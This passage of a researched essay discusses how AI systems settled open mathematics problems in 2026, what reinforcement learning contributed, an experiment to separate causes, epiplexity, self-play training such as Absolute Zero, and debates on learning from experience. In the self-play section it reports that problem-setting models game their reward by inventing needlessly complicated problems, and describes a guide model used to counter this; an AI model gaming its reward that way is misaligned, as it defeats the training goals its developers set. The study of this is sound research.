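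Human direction also varied widely. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI got the cycle double cover proof by telling the model not to give up. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Such prompts add no mathematics, so their effect suggests that the models could already do more than they did with ordinary prompts.

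People did far more in the Navier–Stokes project. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. After the Euler solution appeared, they moved agents from other problems and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated expert guidance, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises.

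The Navier–Stokes project also began with a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had made progress on a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, although the company's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

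OpenAI's accounts are vaguest about RL. The company calls the unit distance system a general-purpose reasoning model that it did not train specifically for mathematics. This rules out a specialised system like AlphaProof, but OpenAI could still have used RL on a wide range of tasks that included mathematics. Wei also worked on the system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes that result to general-purpose RL on tasks that are hard to verify. OpenAI may well have trained the unit distance model in a similar way.

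OpenAI says only that it began training the Navier–Stokes model on August 28 and was still training it when it published the proof. During the project, it switched the agents to a version that had trained for longer. Such rapid improvement would fit RL, but OpenAI does not say how it trained the model or whether the agents needed the newer version to find the proof.

Comparisons between finished models do not show what RL contributed either. Yuen gave the quantum problem to GPT-5.5 a month before the August announcement, and it did not get very far. But the two models may differ in pretraining as well as in RL, and Yuen probably did not give GPT-5.5 the same amount of computing. Fable's five solutions suggest that Astra was less exceptional than it first appeared. The critic Gary Marcus made this point when he complained that OpenAI had used no control group. But Fable is also a finished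 model, so its success does not show what either model could have done without RL.

RL very probably contributed a good deal, because the other explanations partly depend on it. Public experiments such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero show that RL can teach a model to reason at length and correct its own mistakes. A model whose reasoning fails after a few pages would gain little from 88 more hours, and 10,000 copies of it would mostly pass errors to one another. The small experiments on combining skills also show that RL can teach a model to combine known skills in longer chains than it practised. This evidence is not enough to calculate what percentage of the result came from RL, and there may be no such percentage, since each cause could be useless without the others.

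### An experiment that would separate the causes

A company could test what RL contributes by comparing a model saved just before RL with the same model after it. The earlier version would need a little supervised fine-tuning on human solutions to follow instructions. Both would then attempt, say, 200 open problems that people had already stated in Lean, with the same prompt, tools and total number of tokens. The earlier version could use its tokens on many short attempts if that worked better, and Lean would identify any correct proof.

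The token budget should then increase in steps. If the earlier version solved the same problems with 100 times as many tokens, RL would have made the search more efficient without making many more problems solvable. If it still solved none of the 200 problems while the trained version solved about 18 (9%, as in October), the gap could hardly be chance, because no successes in 200 would put the earlier version's true success rate below about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

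The same design can test the other explanations. A single agent and a team of agents could get the same number of tokens, and an expert could guide some runs while others received only the problem. Pretraining is the hardest to test, because the company would have to train another model without part of the literature. For the unit distance problem, it could leave out algebraic number theory and see whether RL led the model to rediscover the parts it needed.

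The experiment would have to use problems that were still unsolved when it began, since a model trained after October may have read the published proofs. The companies would also have to report every failure. Only they have the earlier versions of their best models, and none appears to have published such a comparison.

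## What practice can teach and what needs observation

The AI systems that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026 did so by working out what follows from axioms people already had, without any new measurements of the world. It is less clear how far a system can get by practising alone, since each round trains it on text it wrote itself. A common objection is that it cannot learn anything new this way.

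### The objection from information theory

The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $X$ for the text a model learned from, and $Y$ for whatever the model then writes. The theorem states that

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a nurse writes down the blood pressure of 100 patients. Someone else can copy the readings, average them and write a thousand pages about them, but those pages reveal no more about the patients than the readings did. A model that trains on its own writing is like a reader of those thousand pages.

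The theorem holds only if $Y$ depends on the world through $X$ alone. If the model guesses another patient's blood pressure, and the nurse measures it and reports whether the guess was right, that report adds information. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to RL when the check brings in outside information. But a proof checker such as Lean brings in almost none, because it applies fixed rules of logic that the model could have read in a textbook. By the classical measure, a model that practises with Lean for months gains almost no information, even if it can then prove theorems it could not prove before.

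*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same puzzle in AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. A short program can contain both the rules and the training method, so under the classical theories the finished network contains very little information. Yet its parameters hold megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and strategy.

### Information for a learner with limited time

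The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, just as the definition of π determines its trillionth digit. A player with unlimited computing power could work out the best move immediately and would gain nothing from practice. Real players have limited computing power, and practice lets them do part of the calculation and keep the results.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a learner with a limited amount of computing time. Among all the programs that run within the limit, they look for the program $P$ that makes this total as small as possible:

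$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data $X$ using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and it measures the structure that the learner can find in the data. The second term measures what still looks random.

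A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, or learnable structure, because a very short program can give each toss even odds, and the 1,000 bits still needed to record the results are noise. The sequence 010101… also has almost no structure to learn, but it has no noise. The source code of a large, well-written program has much more structure.

Calculation can create noise. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string of digits. In classical information theory, the string contains no more information than the key, but a learner with limited computing time and no key cannot tell the string from coin tosses.

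Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether calculation can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

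Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite state of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps shift the row by 48 places. The model learned this quickly and then had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress because the results looked random to it. Under rule 54, its predictions kept improving with more computing, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of calculation, so calculation creates something to learn only in some cases.

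The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games presented either with the moves first and the final position last, or the other way round. Working out the final position from the moves is simple bookkeeping, whereas recovering the moves from the final position requires reasoning backwards. Given enough computing power, models learned more structure from the same games in the harder order. A system can therefore create useful exercises by doing something easy and then practising the reverse. The researchers caution, however, that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

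### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues had already built such a training method in *Absolute Zero* (2025). A single language model invents programming exercises and solves them, and Python checks the answers.

The model might write a program that sorts a list and doubles each number, along with the input 3, 1, 2. Python runs the program and gets 2, 4, 6. The training software rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when it runs them twice. It then turns the accepted programs into three kinds of question:

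- The model gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- The model gets the program and the output, and has to find an input that works. Here 1, 2, 3 would be as good as 3, 1, 2.
- The model gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests it on further examples.

Running a program usually takes a fraction of a second, but working out its input from its output can be very hard. The model can therefore create exercises that it cannot yet solve reliably, without anyone having to write the answers.

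A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting an exercise depends on the share $s$ of the model's own attempts that solve it:

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for an exercise that the model always or never solves, because it would provide no signal for learning. The reward is 0.875 for an exercise that the model solves in one of eight attempts.

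The main test started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming. The table compares the resulting model's average scores with those of models that practised on mathematics problems people had selected.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| After Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL on 57,000 selected problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
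| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| After Absolute Zero | 31.6% | 6.8% | 19.2% |
| After RL on selected problems | 33.7% | 7.2% | 20.5% |

Practising on programming exercises it set itself raised the Qwen model's mathematics score by 15 points, though a similar model that practised on real mathematics problems scored higher. The Llama model gained only about three points overall. Even random rewards have raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models, so some of the Qwen gain probably came from abilities the model already had, but single-attempt scores aren't enough to determine how much.

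The "zero" in the method's name refers only to the exercises. Zhao and colleagues supplied one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the model had already learned Python and much else from human text. Larger starting models gained more, with the average score rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

### Why self-set practice stalls

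The gains from a loop like this usually stop, though in principle it could run forever, with harder exercises producing a better solver and a better solver allowing harder exercises. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that several such systems stalled or got worse over many rounds. One of the best known is R-Zero, which trains a problem-setter and a solver from the same base model without any human tasks, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Its performance peaked early and then declined.

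*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that the trouble comes from a difference between games and language. The rules of Go restrict every move and determine who wins, but no rules determine whether a question in ordinary language is sensible or difficult.

Practice on formal problems can go wrong too. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that models that set problems learn to exploit their reward. If the reward is higher for problems the solver rarely solves, the easiest way to increase it is to make problems needlessly complicated.

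Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,323 mathematics problems in Lean, from grade-school to undergraduate level. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model wrote a simpler, related problem, and another copy tried to prove both. A third copy, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward was this score multiplied by a score for difficulty. Without the guide, over 80% of the invented problems eventually had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". With the guide, the share stayed close to that in the original problems.

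The guided system passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and had trained on its successes. The self-play also had human help. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the invented problems, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them.

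*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how filtering out bad exercises before training affects stability. With a strict filter, training stayed stable under every reward tried, even one that rewarded the solver only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. This fits the importance of Python in Absolute Zero, where it rejects faulty exercises as well as marking the solutions.

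Even when training is stable, a model can run out of new things to learn. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use epiplexity to explain why. The problem-setter, the solver and the judge all draw on the same pretrained parameters. They can make the information in those parameters easier to learn from, but a learner of fixed size can absorb only a limited amount of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting progress requires a growing model and new information from outside, such as documents or a world to interact with.

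### Facts that no amount of practice settles

An AI system cannot learn from practice with Python or Lean whether a new drug works. Doctors have to give the drug to people and see what happens. If the laws of physics determine the answer, a large enough computer could simulate the drug's effects without a trial, but nobody has such a computer or knows the exact state of each patient's body.

Such observations take a lot of work to collect. Suppose 50% of patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it. A trial needs nearly 400 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the drug helps only half as much, the trial needs about 1,560 in each. The whole trial produces one result about one drug, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million scored attempts.

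More computing power does not make patients recover faster, so if each trial takes six months and each new design depends on the last result, five rounds still take two and a half years. The exploration that RL relies on is also dangerous in patients, because a bad dose can do permanent harm. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of a DeepMind report, lists the speed of real-world experiments among the main limits on AI progress.

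Software companies can observe people much faster. How a programmer reacts to a suggested line of code depends on the programmer, and no rule determines it in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, Javed describes how Cursor updates the model behind its code-completion tool with data from many users. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article by 张 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes a similar loop for Cursor's Composer model. Every five hours, Cursor tests the latest version and releases it only if it has improved. That allows over 30 updates a week, compared with two drug trials a year.

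Cursor can learn this quickly because many people use its products and a bad suggestion usually does little harm. A robot collects data more slowly and can break things, so developers often train robots in simulators. When the interviewer cited self-driving cars as a success of simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. In his view, the engineers were learning from experience on the cars' behalf.

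### Two companies that bet on experience

David Silver left Google DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Three of the six cofounders who joined later had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that in June the company made a deal with Google Cloud for the chips to build what it calls "superlearners". The investment shows confidence in Silver, whose best-known successes are in games and formal mathematics, but it is not evidence that the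 same approach will work where each attempt is slow and expensive.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They base this goal on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents cannot each hold a complete model of the other, let alone of everything else. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

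They conclude from this that synthetic data are "a big mistake". A program that generates training data describes a world smaller than the real one, and Sutton says it will leave out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data are good. For example, a company using synthetic data to train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who knew what the data should look like, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

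Today's language models mostly stop learning after release. They can use new information in a conversation, but their parameters stay the same. Updating the parameters after every new example causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. The first gives each parameter its own learning rate, so that a new example changes the few parameters that need to change and barely affects the rest. The second is an algorithm called continual backprop. An ordinary network gets random parameters only at the start and gradually loses the variety they provide. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random parameters, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

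Javed does not think developers could simply apply these methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn its learning rates from the beginning. The methods are still a research plan, without a demonstration that a system as large as a chatbot can learn this way.

Sutton also says nobody has built a system that learns a model of the world and plans with it. As stated, this is wrong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves in board games and Atari games, and planned with those predictions. Javed's narrower version is easier to defend. He says no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, such as taking a flight to another city, which covers thousands of smaller actions.

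### Human data as a starting point

The main argument against training without human data is that exploration would take too long. If a network with random parameters chose among 100,000 tokens at each step, it would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. Andrej Karpathy similarly argued in 2025 that human data provide a starting point that makes exploration practical. AlphaZero could learn without human data only because even games between random players produce winners.

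John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, three researchers at smaller AI companies, discussed the same question in September with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张, Millidge said that training on synthetic reasoning text takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state before RL starts. If that is right, RL refines behaviour the model already has instead of teaching it from nothing, and the synthetic data that Sutton rejects account for much of what current models can do.

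O'Neill described a difficulty for continual learning. Models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by imitation. RL preserves those abilities better because it changes the parameters very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Sutton and Javed would answer that this difficulty is why the field needs different algorithms.

The two sides' views on pretraining are closer than their slogans. Javed says developers can pretrain a model as much as they like, provided it keeps learning afterwards. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, and expects future developers to copy an experienced agent instead of training each new one from scratch. The two sides disagree mainly about whether human data will eventually limit systems, and whether current methods can be extended to learning from the physical world.

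Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and may be at risk once continual learning works. He and Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years, but he concedes that just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts today.

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to develop as language models did, first through large-scale imitation and then through RL in simulators. Schulman expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work on a computer within three or four years. His prediction doesn't cover physical work, where Millidge sees the greatest risk of disappointment. If AI abilities haven't exploded by 2036, Millidge thinks the most likely reason is that systems excel at every benchmark but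 still can't cope with the gap between simulation and reality.

In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay from the DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) names four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence without committing to one: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. Several could advance together. For example, a system that learns continually might count as a new paradigm and still start from a model trained on human text.
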